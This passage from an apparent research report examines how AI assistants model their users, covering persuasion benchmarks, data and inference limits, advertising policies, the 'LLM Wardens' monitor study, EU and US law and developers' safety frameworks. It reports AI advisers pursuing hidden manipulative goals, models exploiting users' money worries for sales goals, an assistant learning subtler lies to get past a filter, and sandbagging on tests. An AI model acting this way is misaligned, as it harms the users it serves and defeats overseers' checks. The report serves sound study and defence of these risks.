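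The inferred profiles are the closest thing to a measure of depth, because a system had to work them out for itself. With a profile from the small trained model, DeepSeek-v3.2 achieved 70% of the gain it got from the true one. But the inferred profiles scored only 49 to 54 out of 100 for similarity to the true profiles. Even the least similar profiles scored 43 to 48, so a score near 50 doesn't mean that the models got half of the facts right. Han and colleagues conclude that finding the details relevant to a conversation matters more than reconstructing the whole profile.

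The 18% gain looks large beside the results of trials with real people, where personalization added less than half a percentage point in the largest study. The two figures use different scales, but Ψ-Bench probably exaggerates the value of a profile. Its clients are models acting out the same profile that the persuader reads, so everything in it can affect them, while real people also react to things that no profile mentions.

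Two checks suggest that Ψ-Bench's simulation is only moderately realistic. In the first, Han and colleagues asked simulated clients to write the final reply in real Reddit debates, then tested whether those replies showed which posters had changed their minds. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the clients scored 0.67 with a profile and 0.61 without one. In the second, five people held 50 conversations with a persuader, and simulated versions of them did the same. The persuader's scores in the two sets correlated at 0.45 to 0.50. Ψ-Bench can help compare how well models use a profile, but it is a poor guide to how much real people would change their minds.

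### Exploiting a weakness the person only implied

The fourth measure is Jiang and colleagues' difference-in-differences. Their customers stated their weaknesses outright, so a test of user modeling would also need customers who only imply a weakness, like the woman with the banking app. If a sales goal made a model exploit implied money worries about as often as stated ones, the model must have inferred the implied worries. If it exploited only the stated ones, it might have failed to infer the others, or inferred them without using them. Testers could distinguish these two cases by measuring, in bits, how well the model can detect financial strain in the same messages.

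### Finding people who can supply the true answers

The studies of donated ChatGPT histories show that people will provide both their conversations and some facts about themselves. Donors could also answer questions about their finances, health and recent decisions, and researchers could withhold the answers from the developer. Answers about things that change, such as financial strain, would have to date from about the same time as the messages.

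Volunteers may not represent the people most at risk. Someone in serious trouble may be unwilling to donate their conversations, and someone who hides an illness from an assistant may hide it from researchers too. Studying rare traits also requires many donors. If 1% of users are in a crisis, 1,000 donors would include only about ten. Chat histories also describe relatives and colleagues who never agreed to take part. Researchers could remove those passages, but a worry about a sick parent may be one of the best clues to the user's own state.

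Persuasion tests also have an ethical limit. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause participants real harm, so people in their studies risked no more than a small bonus. King says Google DeepMind is exploring how to test manipulation ethically in conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be easier to influence.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

A test can underestimate how much a model can infer about its users. Testers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability, and a test that does too little of it will produce a falsely reassuring score. Refusals can lower the score, and they probably explain why the larger Llama model named users' gender less accurately than a decoder that read its activations.

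Testing a model without further training can also underestimate what someone could get from it with modest effort. The small model in Ψ-Bench scored 45.1 for similarity before its training and 55.0 afterward, which put it ahead of much larger models that had no such training.

A model might also recognize a test and hold back. Google DeepMind's assessment of Gemini 4 Argon's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Tests of user modeling need to check for these too, especially if models learn that guessing personal facts is undesirable.

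Testers can ask a model direct questions, see whether its replies change with the user, read its activations, or train it for the task. Testing a model trained for the task shows what a determined company or attacker could achieve, while testing the ordinary product shows what most users encounter. Training can also teach a model new associations, so a high score afterward does not prove that the original model was already making those inferences about its users.

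### How far simulated users can replace people

Simulated users make tests cheap and easy to repeat, and researchers can give them serious vulnerabilities without hurting anyone. But they change how the model being tested behaves. In simulated policy conversations, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering. Both figures were more than twice the rates with real people.

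Simulated users also change their minds differently from real people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after each message from GPT-5, instead of only before and after the conversation. They sorted 84 people by how their opinions changed. Forty-four barely changed their opinions, while the other 40 changed theirs a lot early on and then partly changed back.

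An AI judge then rated how human the conversations and changes of opinion looked. Real people scored 80 out of 100, and ordinary simulated users scored 65. Moore and colleagues also built simulated users with a separate probability model that updated their beliefs after each message, and these scored 81. The choice of simulated user affected which AI models appeared most persuasive, so a ranking based on one kind of simulated user may reflect the simulation more than the models. The human-likeness scores have a similar weakness because they depend on the AI judge's standard of what looks human.

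The way researchers create simulated users is also a problem for measuring depth. They usually write a profile first and have a model produce messages to match it, so the messages may contain clearer clues than a real person would give. Probes trained on artificial prompts did far worse on natural conversations, as described earlier. Developers could still use simulated users for frequent checks during training if they regularly compared the results with tests on donated histories.

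### Whether a score can separate help from harm

The banking example shows why accuracy alone cannot. As before, the invented scores are 10 points if the customer is short of money and −2 if she is not. If 20% of customers are short of money, offering everyone the cheaper plan or pushing the loan on everyone has an expected score of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4 per customer.

If the bank approaches only the half in which 38% are short of money, the expected score is 0.38 × 10 − 0.62 × 2 = 2.56 for each customer approached and zero for the others, an average of 1.28. The same 0.17 bits therefore more than triple both the helpful offer's value to customers and the harmful offer's value to the lender.

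Predicting choices more accurately is just as neutral. A gain in persuasion is ambiguous too, because the profile may have helped the model find a reason that matters to the person or a fear that stops them from thinking clearly. To tell which happened, testers would have to examine the replies and ask people weeks later whether they stood by their decisions.

The exploitation measure detects harmful behavior, but a low score does not mean that a model's user modeling is shallow. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the operator's goal, yet it may model customers in great depth.

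Testers could instead run each model twice on the same users, once to help them and once to sell them something they do not need, and measure how much the profile changes the outcome for the user in each case. Ideally, the profile would make the help much better and the sales pitch no more harmful. But if a model does little harm only because it learned restraint in training, someone with access to its weights may be able to train that restraint away. For open-weight models, testers should try to remove the restraint themselves and then repeat the sales test.

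## What limits on user modeling are possible, and what do they cost?

A company can limit user modeling by keeping less data, by stopping a model from inferring certain traits, or by forbidding some uses of what the model has inferred. A separate system can also monitor the conversation and warn the user. Lawmakers have made some of these limits mandatory. Each limit makes the AI less helpful in some way, and several need a user model to work.

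### Keeping less data

Data minimization means collecting and keeping only what a service needs. An assistant's written profile of a user is fairly easy to delete because it is separate from the model. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) explains that saved memories are typically stored in a form that a company can search and correct like any other database, unlike what the model learned in training.

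However, copies of a user's data can remain after the user deletes the original. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default, and users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit. But if human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. In a help page about connecting Gmail and Photos to its search engine, Google says it may train models on summaries and inferences drawn from a user's emails and photos, after taking steps to reduce the personal information in them. Disconnecting the apps does not delete the user's search history, which the user has to delete separately.

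Letting memories expire does little to stop a model from inferring stable traits. As described earlier, Llama 3.3 and Claude needed only a small part of a person's chat history or interview to infer most of what they could from the whole. Expiry is more useful for isolated facts, such as one mention of an illness two years ago, and for preferences the user no longer has.

Expiring old notes can also delete facts that should last. Loomba and Leong describe a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. A memory system that infers too much might record that the user is no longer allergic. Expiry would eventually remove that mistake, but if it applied to every note, it would also remove the record of a real allergy.

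Some products are designed not to store certain categories of information, as Claude's memory is with immigration status. This limit fails whenever the system doesn't recognize the category. ChatGPT's memory held sensitive facts about many of the people who donated their records, although OpenAI says it trained the system not to save such facts unless asked. An ordinary note can also imply a sensitive fact. For example, a saved travel preference for hotels near a dialysis clinic implies a health condition.

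A company can also keep the profile on the user's device, so its servers hold no collection of profiles that a thief could steal or its advertising department could use. But the leading models are too large to run on a phone, so the phone has to send the relevant parts of the profile with each request. The user still has to trust the company not to keep them.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a position paper by Cristina Gârbacea, recommends federated learning and differential privacy. In federated learning, devices train copies of a shared model and send back the model changes instead of the data. Differential privacy adds random noise so that the result barely depends on any one person's data. Both make it harder to learn about an individual from the shared model. Neither hides users from their own assistants, which need the individual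 details that the noise obscures.

### Blocking inferences

The simplest way to limit inference is to tell a model not to guess, as Google DeepMind did in its five-day trial. A developer can also train the model to decline when asked for a user's religion or income, but such training may only change what the model writes. One of the Llama models described earlier tended not to name a user's gender, but a decoder could still read a guess from its activations. A model that still uses a trait without mentioning it is harder to audit than one that states its guess.

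A better training target is the effect of a user's trait on the reply. The developer writes pairs of conversations that differ only in a clue about the user, such as a name, and penalizes the model when its answers differ. This works for traits that should not affect the answer, but it would do harm where the trait matters. A pregnant woman, for example, may need a different answer to a question about drug doses.

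Engineers can also edit the model's internal representations. Suppose d is a direction of length 1 along which the activations h encode whether a user is short of money. Replacing h with h − (h·d)d removes the component along d, so a probe that reads only this direction gives the same output for every user.

The network may still recover the fact after an edit, because its later layers can draw on the user's words again and other directions represent related facts, such as an overdraft. Edits can also have side effects. Holmov and colleagues found that editing one trait often changed others. If the model's weights are public, anyone can undo the edit or train the ability back in.

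More fundamentally, it is hard to stop a capable model from making inferences within a conversation because they depend partly on the understanding it needs to answer. In the banking example, the woman's questions raised the probability that she was short of money from 10% to 70%. That raises the odds from 1:9 to 7:3, so questions like hers must be 21 times as common among customers who are short of money as among the rest. To make this inference, a model only has to understand the questions and know something about who tends to ask them. It has to understand them anyway to help her. She wants to know what happens if her rent leaves the account before her payment arrives, so the model has to represent the possibility that her balance won't cover her rent, which is almost the fact the limit was meant to hide.

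Limits on inference are therefore more practical in the systems around the model. A company can prohibit recording income in automatically written user profiles and check the profiles for violations. It can also show users what the system has inferred and let them change it, as the dashboard described earlier did.

### Barring profiles from advertising

A limit on use allows an assistant to use information about a user for one purpose but not another. Advertising is the best test of such limits so far, because three of the largest AI companies have published rules for it.

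OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 for users of its free and cheapest plans. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads appear below the answers and run on separate systems, and advertisers cannot alter what ChatGPT writes and never receive users' chats or memories. Meta (2025) announced that from December 16, 2025, it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads they see. For example, someone who chats about hiking might see ads for hiking boots. Fortune (2025) reported that users could not opt out, and that the change would not at first apply in the European Union, the UK or South Korea.

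Google has separate rules for its Gemini app and its search engine. In the Gemini privacy notice, Google promises that it does not use Gemini chats to show ads. But in October 2026 it changed its privacy policy so that information from connected Gmail, Photos and Drive accounts can shape ads in AI Mode, the chatbot version of its search engine (Osmundson, 2026, *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*).

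| Company | What can shape the ads | What the company excludes | What users can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The current conversation and, with personalization on, past chats and memory | Ads in conversations about health, politics or personal vulnerability, and all political ads | Turn off personalization, pay for a plan without ads, or accept lower usage limits |
| Meta | Conversations with Meta AI | Religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, race or ethnicity, philosophical beliefs and union membership | Adjust their ad preferences |
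| Google | In AI Mode, information from connected Gmail, Photos and Drive accounts | Chats in the Gemini app | Disconnect the accounts |

OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated in November 2026, has the broadest exclusions. Its definition of personal vulnerability includes grief, loneliness, relationship distress, unstable housing and serious financial hardship. Meta's list closely follows the categories that European privacy law treats as sensitive, and leaves out debt and loneliness. It also applies only to ads, although the same conversations influence which posts and videos people see.

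OpenAI's rule is still hard to apply to the woman with the overdraft, because a ban on advertising to vulnerable people requires some way of recognizing them. The company allows ads for personal loans from lenders it has approved in the US. Its system could show her one of these ads unless it infers from her three questions that she is in serious financial hardship, which she never said.

The rule also applies to individual conversations rather than to people, so a user who discusses her debts on Monday can still see ads when she plans a trip on Friday. If personalization is on, ChatGPT may use past chats and memory to choose those ads. If it is off, ChatGPT can still use the current conversation. OpenAI tells advertisers on its help page that they can supply "context hints" describing the conversations in which their products may be relevant, so a lender can reach people who are asking about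 loans without needing a profile of them.

Voluntary limits can also change. Google had promised since 2017 not to show ads based on people's Gmail messages. Asked in mid-2026 whether Google used its new Personal Intelligence feature to target ads, a spokesperson said this was "not the case today", according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google promised not to show ads based on your emails*. The October change came a few months later and affects only people who have turned the feature on, as Shah (2026) points out in *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?*. Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* now says that Google never uses personal data in Photos for ads unless the user makes it available to a service that supports ads, such as Search.

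Google's promise about Gemini chats may be the next to change. Dosi (2026) reports in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* that a Google DeepMind job listing points to plans for ads based on Gemini conversations. Google says it will tell users clearly if the policy changes.

### Pricing and politics

A seller who knows what each customer would pay can profit from that knowledge without persuading anyone. Suppose half of a service's customers would pay up to $20, half would pay up to $10, and serving them costs nothing. At a single price of $10, everyone buys, and the average customer gets $5 more in value than they paid. If the seller instead charges each person the most they would pay, its average income per customer rises from $10 to $15, and the customers' gain disappears. People with an urgent need would often pay the most. But if the seller had been charging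 everyone $20, personalized prices could let it serve people who couldn't afford that, and a complete ban would remove this benefit.

OpenAI bars ads for political candidates, parties and policies, as well as ads from government bodies. The ban applies only to ads, so it doesn't cover what the model writes when a user asks about an election, or what a campaign does with a chatbot it builds on someone else's model. A consumer app's advertising rules leave the same gap in commerce, because a business can write a sales goal into the standing instructions of its own assistant.

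### A second model that watches the conversation

If an operator cannot be trusted to limit itself, users could have a monitor of their own. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested such a monitor, called a warden, on 120 people. It is a language model that reads the conversation between a person and an AI. After each message from the AI, it either sends nothing or sends the person a private note of two or three sentences, with a warning and one concrete suggestion. The warden cannot see the AI's private reasoning or block its messages.

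Each participant went through four scenarios in random order:

- **Hiring:** choosing between two candidates with the help of an AI consultant, who might favor the weaker one.
- **File access:** setting up a website with a coding assistant, which might ask for access to the person's entire home folder.
- **Board pitch:** choosing a safe or a bold business plan, where a dishonest AI pushed the bold one although the data suggested it might pay less.
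- **Investment:** choosing one of three funds with an AI broker, who might promote a poor fund that paid the broker a high fee.

The AI had a hidden goal in two of the four scenarios, chosen at random, and gave honest help in the other two. The researchers gave only some participants a warden. Gemini 3 Flash was the AI adviser, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash was the warden.

The AI with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was 45 percentage points in the investment scenario, 39 for file access, 38 for the board pitch and 19 for hiring, where it was not statistically significant.

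Wardens also made people suspicious of honest advice. The share of people who made the right decision with an honest AI fell by 8.6 percentage points on average. In the hiring scenario, the warden often misclassified ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment scenario, it sometimes classified advice about the best expected return as manipulation. The harm was smaller for file access, where people usually offered the honest assistant a few specific files instead of a whole folder. For the board pitch, the warden led more people to the better choice.

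These figures suggest that if a share s of conversations have a hidden goal, a warden prevents 35s bad decisions per hundred conversations and causes 8.6(1 − s). It prevents more than it causes when s is above about 20%. If being manipulated is five times as harmful as distrusting good advice, that threshold falls to about 5%. A warden therefore makes more sense for a conversation with a lender's sales assistant than for every question a person asks.

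### The personalized condition

Wachowiak and colleagues also tested whether information about the person helped the AI reach its hidden goal. In one of each participant's two adversarial conversations, the AI received their scores on five broad personality traits and their answers to questions about chatbots, programming and investing. The information made no significant difference in any scenario. The AI's success rate changed by −0.2 points for file access, +3.7 for investment, −18.8 for hiring and +20.1 for the board pitch, averaging about +1.

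With 240 adversarial conversations, each scenario had only about 30 with the profile and 30 without, so even differences of 20 points could be chance. The researchers acknowledge that the study may have been too small to detect an effect. The result is consistent with the large political trials, where personalization added little, but it cannot rule out a moderate effect. A short personality test also provides much less information about a user than months of chat history.

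The researchers then ran 16,212 conversations across 14 scenarios, with language models in place of the people. The adversary, an AI with a hidden goal, succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden and 12.3% with one, but the warden also lowered the success of honest AIs by 14.8 points. A warden as capable as the adversary cut the adversary's success to 10.8%, and even one no more capable than the model it was protecting cut it to 13.5%. The adversary's success rate was 23 points lower when the warden could explain its concern than when it could only send a fixed warning.

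The adversary's success rate ranged from 24.5% to 50% depending on the simulated target's personality, but the adversary did no better when given the target's profile. An attacker could still use such profiles to decide whom to approach. The simulated targets followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, so the simulations are more useful for comparing wardens than for predicting human behavior.

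A warden has to read everything the user writes, including the facts a limit on data was meant to protect, so Wachowiak and colleagues suggest running it on the user's device. The warden could also be biased against certain values or groups, and a company that controlled it could use it to persuade users too. An AI trained to get past wardens might learn subtler methods, as the booking assistant described earlier did when a filter blocked its lies.

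### European law

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited two kinds of manipulation since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both prohibitions apply only if the system materially distorts a person's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

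Either provision can apply because of a system's effect, even if nobody intended that effect. Under the act's introductory text, the harms covered include serious financial harm and harm that builds up over time, but ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself manipulative.

In the banking example, the woman's lack of money could count as an economic situation under Article 5(1)(b). Her anxiety at one in the morning is probably not one of the vulnerabilities it lists, so a regulator would have to show that the assistant used manipulative or deceptive techniques. In either case, a pitch that frightened her but did not sell her the loan might escape the ban unless it was likely to cause significant harm.

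The GDPR, the EU's privacy law since 2018, regulates the user model itself. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their economic situation, health, interests or behavior. Several of its rules apply to what an assistant infers:

- Article 5 requires companies to collect data for specified purposes, to keep no more than they need, and to keep it accurate. Article 16 lets people have wrong data corrected.
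- Article 9 restricts the processing of sensitive data, such as health and political opinions, which usually requires explicit consent. In 2022, the EU's highest court ruled that this includes data from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact.
- Article 21 gives people an absolute right to object to profiling for direct marketing.
- Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan.

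Article 22 of the GDPR covers less than it may seem to. It probably applies when a bank's software rejects a customer's loan application, but probably not when the bank's AI assistant persuades her to apply for an expensive loan, because that decision is formally hers.

Consent covers only some of the processing used for personalization. Under its privacy notice, Google relies on consent for the memory feature, but on its "legitimate interests" for customizing Gemini with a user's location and past conversations. People can object to processing based on legitimate interests, but Google does not have to ask them first.

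Other EU laws limit particular uses. The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from targeting ads with profiles based on sensitive data, and from showing profile-based ads to users they know are minors. Since October 2025, a separate regulation has required a person's explicit consent before their personal data is used to target online political ads, and has banned targeting those ads with profiles based on sensitive data. Sellers must also tell consumers when an automated system has personalized a price. OpenAI chose not to offer personalized ads in Europe at first, which suggests that these rules affect what companies do, though the company does not give a reason.

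### US state laws

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises, but the company can still announce a new policy for the future. The states have passed differing rules.

| Law | In force since | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California Consumer Privacy Act | 2020 | Treats inferences used to profile someone as personal information |
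| Washington's My Health My Data Act | March 2024 | Covers health facts inferred from other data, and requires consent to collect more than a service needs |
| Utah's law on mental health chatbots | May 2025 | Bars these chatbots from using what people write to choose or tailor ads, except ads for the chatbot itself |
| New York's law on AI companions | November 2025 | Requires a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services |
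| New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | November 2025 | Requires a notice when an algorithm has set a price using the customer's personal data |
| California's law on companion chatbots (SB 243) | January 2026 | Requires a suicide prevention procedure and extra protections for users known to be minors |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | January 2026 | Bans AI designed to manipulate people into self-harm, violence or crime |

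Loomba and Leong note that California treats inferences as personal information, so the law can cover what an assistant concludes about someone as well as what that person says. From January 2027, other California rules will let people opt out of some automated decisions about matters such as lending, housing and jobs.

Utah's law comes closest to a true limit on use. The chatbot may respond to a user's depression, but the company may not base advertising on what the user wrote. The law covers only mental health chatbots, though many people discuss their troubles with general assistants. The Texas law requires intent, so it would not cover a model that learned to manipulate people as a side effect of training.

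### What people lose when a system knows less

Kirk and colleagues list benefits that strict limits would put at risk. A model with information about its user needs fewer instructions, can account for a medical history or a limited budget, and can adapt to disabilities and dialects that standard models serve badly. Control is also a benefit, because people who shape how an assistant behaves may feel that it belongs to them.

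If inference were banned, users would have to state every preference themselves. Kirk and colleagues warn that this burden may fall more heavily on members of minority communities, who may have to correct the standard model again and again, than on people whose needs it already matches. Learning from explicit ratings may also reinforce people's existing preferences more than learning from passive signals does, though Kirk and colleagues expect passive signals to make profiling and privacy violations more likely.

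The proposal has three levels of limits. Laws forbid some personalization, such as adapting a model to produce incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company sets its own limits, for example on extreme political views. Users can personalize whatever remains, such as reading level, style and memory. These limits mainly govern what users may have a model do for them. The loan pitch concerns what an operator may do to a user, which users cannot control through their own settings.

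Gârbacea makes a stronger case for personalization. The position paper argues that a model trained on average preferences imposes its raters' tastes on everyone else. It cites gains of 15–30% for personalized models over unpersonalized ones on writing and prediction tasks. It also cites a study in which neutral essays on contested questions became nearly 70% more common after people had used language models extensively, which suggests that shared models can make opinions more uniform.

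Gârbacea responds to the objection that detailed profiles enable manipulation by arguing that pushing everyone toward majority norms is also manipulation, and that the risks of personalization are manageable while the harms of refusing it are certain. The first argument is weak because a standard answer, though it may suit someone badly, cannot be targeted at a person who is frightened about rent. The second depends on how well the safeguards work, and there is still little evidence on wardens and advertising rules.

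The paper's test of what to personalize is its more useful part. Tone, length, format and level of expertise mainly affect the user, so a system may adapt them freely. Factual accuracy and safety information must stay the same for everyone. On politically sensitive topics and in conversations with vulnerable people, a system may personalize only with transparency and user control. The paper also suggests that a system that is unsure of a preference should ask instead of guessing.

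These categories apply to replies, so they leave the user model largely unchanged. To explain a mortgage at the right level, an assistant has to estimate how much the customer understands, and a seller could use the same estimate to predict what the customer won't notice.

### Recognizing children and people in crisis

Some protections require a system to infer more about users' attributes from their behavior. OpenAI does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. When it cannot rely on a stated age, it predicts the person's age from how long the account has existed, when and how they use it, and what they talk about.

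Age prediction can miss minors or mistake adults for minors. In a hypothetical example, 10% of users are minors, and a system detects 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. Of every 1,000 users, it correctly flags 90 minors, misses 10, and wrongly flags 45 adults, so a third of the people it treats as minors are adults. Real systems may do better or worse, but age was the trait Llama 3.3 predicted least well from ChatGPT histories. Wrongly flagged adults could prove their age with an identity document, but that would give the company more sensitive data. Without prediction, a company would have to trust the ages people give or check everyone.

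This problem is harder in crisis detection because crises are rare. If one user in 1,000 is in crisis, and a system detects 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else, only about one flag in twelve is correct. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the system responds to a flag. Showing a helpline number to eleven people who don't need it does little harm, but refusing to help them, or recording a mental illness in their profiles, could do real damage. Some models already refuse harmless tasks more often when a user's profile mentions a mental health condition.

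A ban on inferring age or distress would remove protections that California and New York now require of some chatbots. A narrower rule would let a system make these inferences only to protect users. The system could check each conversation for signs of crisis, use the result to choose a safer reply or withhold an ad, and then delete the result without passing it to the memory or advertising systems. Age is harder to treat this way because the system would have to predict it again in every conversation.

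## Should AI developers track and cap user modeling as they do cyber and biological capabilities?

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published rules for capabilities that could cause severe harm. None of the thresholds in their main safety frameworks concerns user modeling itself. The closest subject is harmful manipulation, which the three companies treat differently.

### What the frameworks cover

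Google DeepMind has the clearest threshold. Version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, sets critical capability levels, at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, so that severe harm can reasonably be expected. The company calls this level exploratory and may change it substantially.

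Before releasing such a model to the public, the company would need safeguards against misuse and a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It would also protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, against theft. Google DeepMind recommends the same security level for manipulation as for cyberattacks and biological weapons. It argues against much more expensive security because harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. Version 3.1 also added lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from misaligned models, but not from manipulation.

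OpenAI tracked persuasion until April 2025, when its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) limited tracking to biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and it concluded that persuasion did not fit its criteria. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that it would handle persuasion in other ways, including through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

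The 2025 framework also created research categories for capabilities that do not meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI put five capabilities in these categories, including sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), but left out persuasion.

OpenAI addressed harmful manipulation again in a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules. The framework also covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It sets three tiers of capability for each of those risks but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. The company believes that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation risks better than testing beforehand.

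Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), but considered the capability "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. The current version (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It has no separate threshold for manipulation or cyberattacks, though developers may have to show that their models are not inclined to manipulate people. Anthropic covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation in its Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, which has a tiered system for evaluating models, according to Anthropic (2026).

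### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission planned to start enforcing those obligations in August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The part of the Code on severe risks, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must always assess.

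The Code's definition covers distorting the behavior or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting". It emphasizes influence that builds over several turns of conversation and that people cannot reasonably detect. "Personalised targeting" is the closest any of these texts comes to user modeling, but it refers to one use of a user model, not the ability to build one. OpenAI's definition omits the phrase and focuses on influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns.

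For each of the four risks, the Code requires measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Developers may use other criteria only for risks outside the four. OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with this rule, though the Code leaves some room for alternative methods that work at least as well.

Developers also have to test a model under conditions that match its expected use, including the software and tools around it, and this requirement could matter more for user modeling. For an assistant with memory, it could reasonably mean testing for manipulation with months of stored history, which the published tests described earlier did not do.

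Critics of the Code doubt that developers can apply its wording on manipulation. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) calls the language abstract and asks that it name concrete threats, such as attempts to keep people from voting. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, argued in *EU AI Act*, a comment on an earlier draft, that cyberattacks were by far the most concrete of the four risks. It thought the other three set open developers an impossible task.

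The companies that signed the Code are still discussing what to test. At one meeting with the Commission, they considered how to define realistic scenarios involving chatbots, other applications and widely distributed AI-generated content, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. In July 2026, the Commission's AI Office raised the idea of supplementing pre-release tests with information from real-world use, CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports.

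### What a threshold triggers

When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer usually has to add safeguards and only rarely has to halt development. Under OpenAI's cybersecurity rules, a model has High capability if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI may still release it, but only with sufficient safeguards against misuse and stronger security. A model has Critical capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

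OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would have to acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do when it judges how much risk a release would add.

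Treating user modeling like cyber and biological capabilities would therefore mean testing for it and adding safeguards at set levels, with a true cap only at the highest level. But the usual safeguards do not transfer easily, because user modeling happens during ordinary requests. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon and scan conversations for such requests, but user modeling has no comparable group of requests to refuse.

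Security measures leave a similar gap. Protecting a model's weights keeps thieves from obtaining a model that can help build a weapon, but it doesn't protect user profiles, which companies store separately. Someone could steal only the profiles and analyze them with any other capable model. Safeguards for user modeling would have to cover the whole product, including what stored information the model can use, what goals an operator can give it, and who can export the profiles.

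### Testing user modeling against OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path to severe harm |
| Measurable | Tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | A plausible scenario that reaches OpenAI's definition of severe harm |
| Net new | An outcome that nobody could achieve at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021 |
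| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel immediately, or that nobody can feasibly repair |

User modeling could plausibly lead to large-scale harm. An attacker who gained control of a popular assistant or its stored profiles could use it to spread a false warning about a bank, picking out the customers most likely to believe it and giving each of them the version they would find most convincing. Enough withdrawals could start a bank run. A model could also manipulate a few people whose decisions matter, such as a finance minister or the engineers who oversee the model itself. A small average effect in an online survey is weak evidence of what a model could achieve with one such person over a year.

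The evidence supports parts of these paths. A model has written a phishing email from a profile of its target, and most models in one large test used customers' distress or money worries to pursue an operator's sales goal. Nobody has demonstrated a whole path, but OpenAI's criterion requires only that one can be identified, so user modeling probably meets it.

**Measurable.** Researchers can measure how much a model infers about people and how much a profile adds to persuasion. The number of people they need depends on the size of the effect. Suppose changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, and testers compare a persuader that has profiles with one that does not. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points at the usual level of significance, each group needs about this many people:

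n = 2 × 2.8² × 20² / δ²

Detecting a difference of 0.43 points, as found in the largest political trial, requires an n of about 34,000, while detecting a difference of 5 points requires only about 250. A company could therefore check before each major release for a large jump, which is mainly what a threshold needs to catch. It could not follow gradual growth this way.

It is harder to show that a user-modeling score tracks the potential for severe harm, and user modeling only partly meets this criterion. Domain experts developed OpenAI's biological tests, which follow five stages of creating a threat, from the first idea to the release. Nobody has mapped the stages of mass manipulation in this way or shown which of them depend on a deep user model. Having legitimate uses does not rule a capability out, since some of the knowledge covered by the biological tests also helps legitimate scientists.

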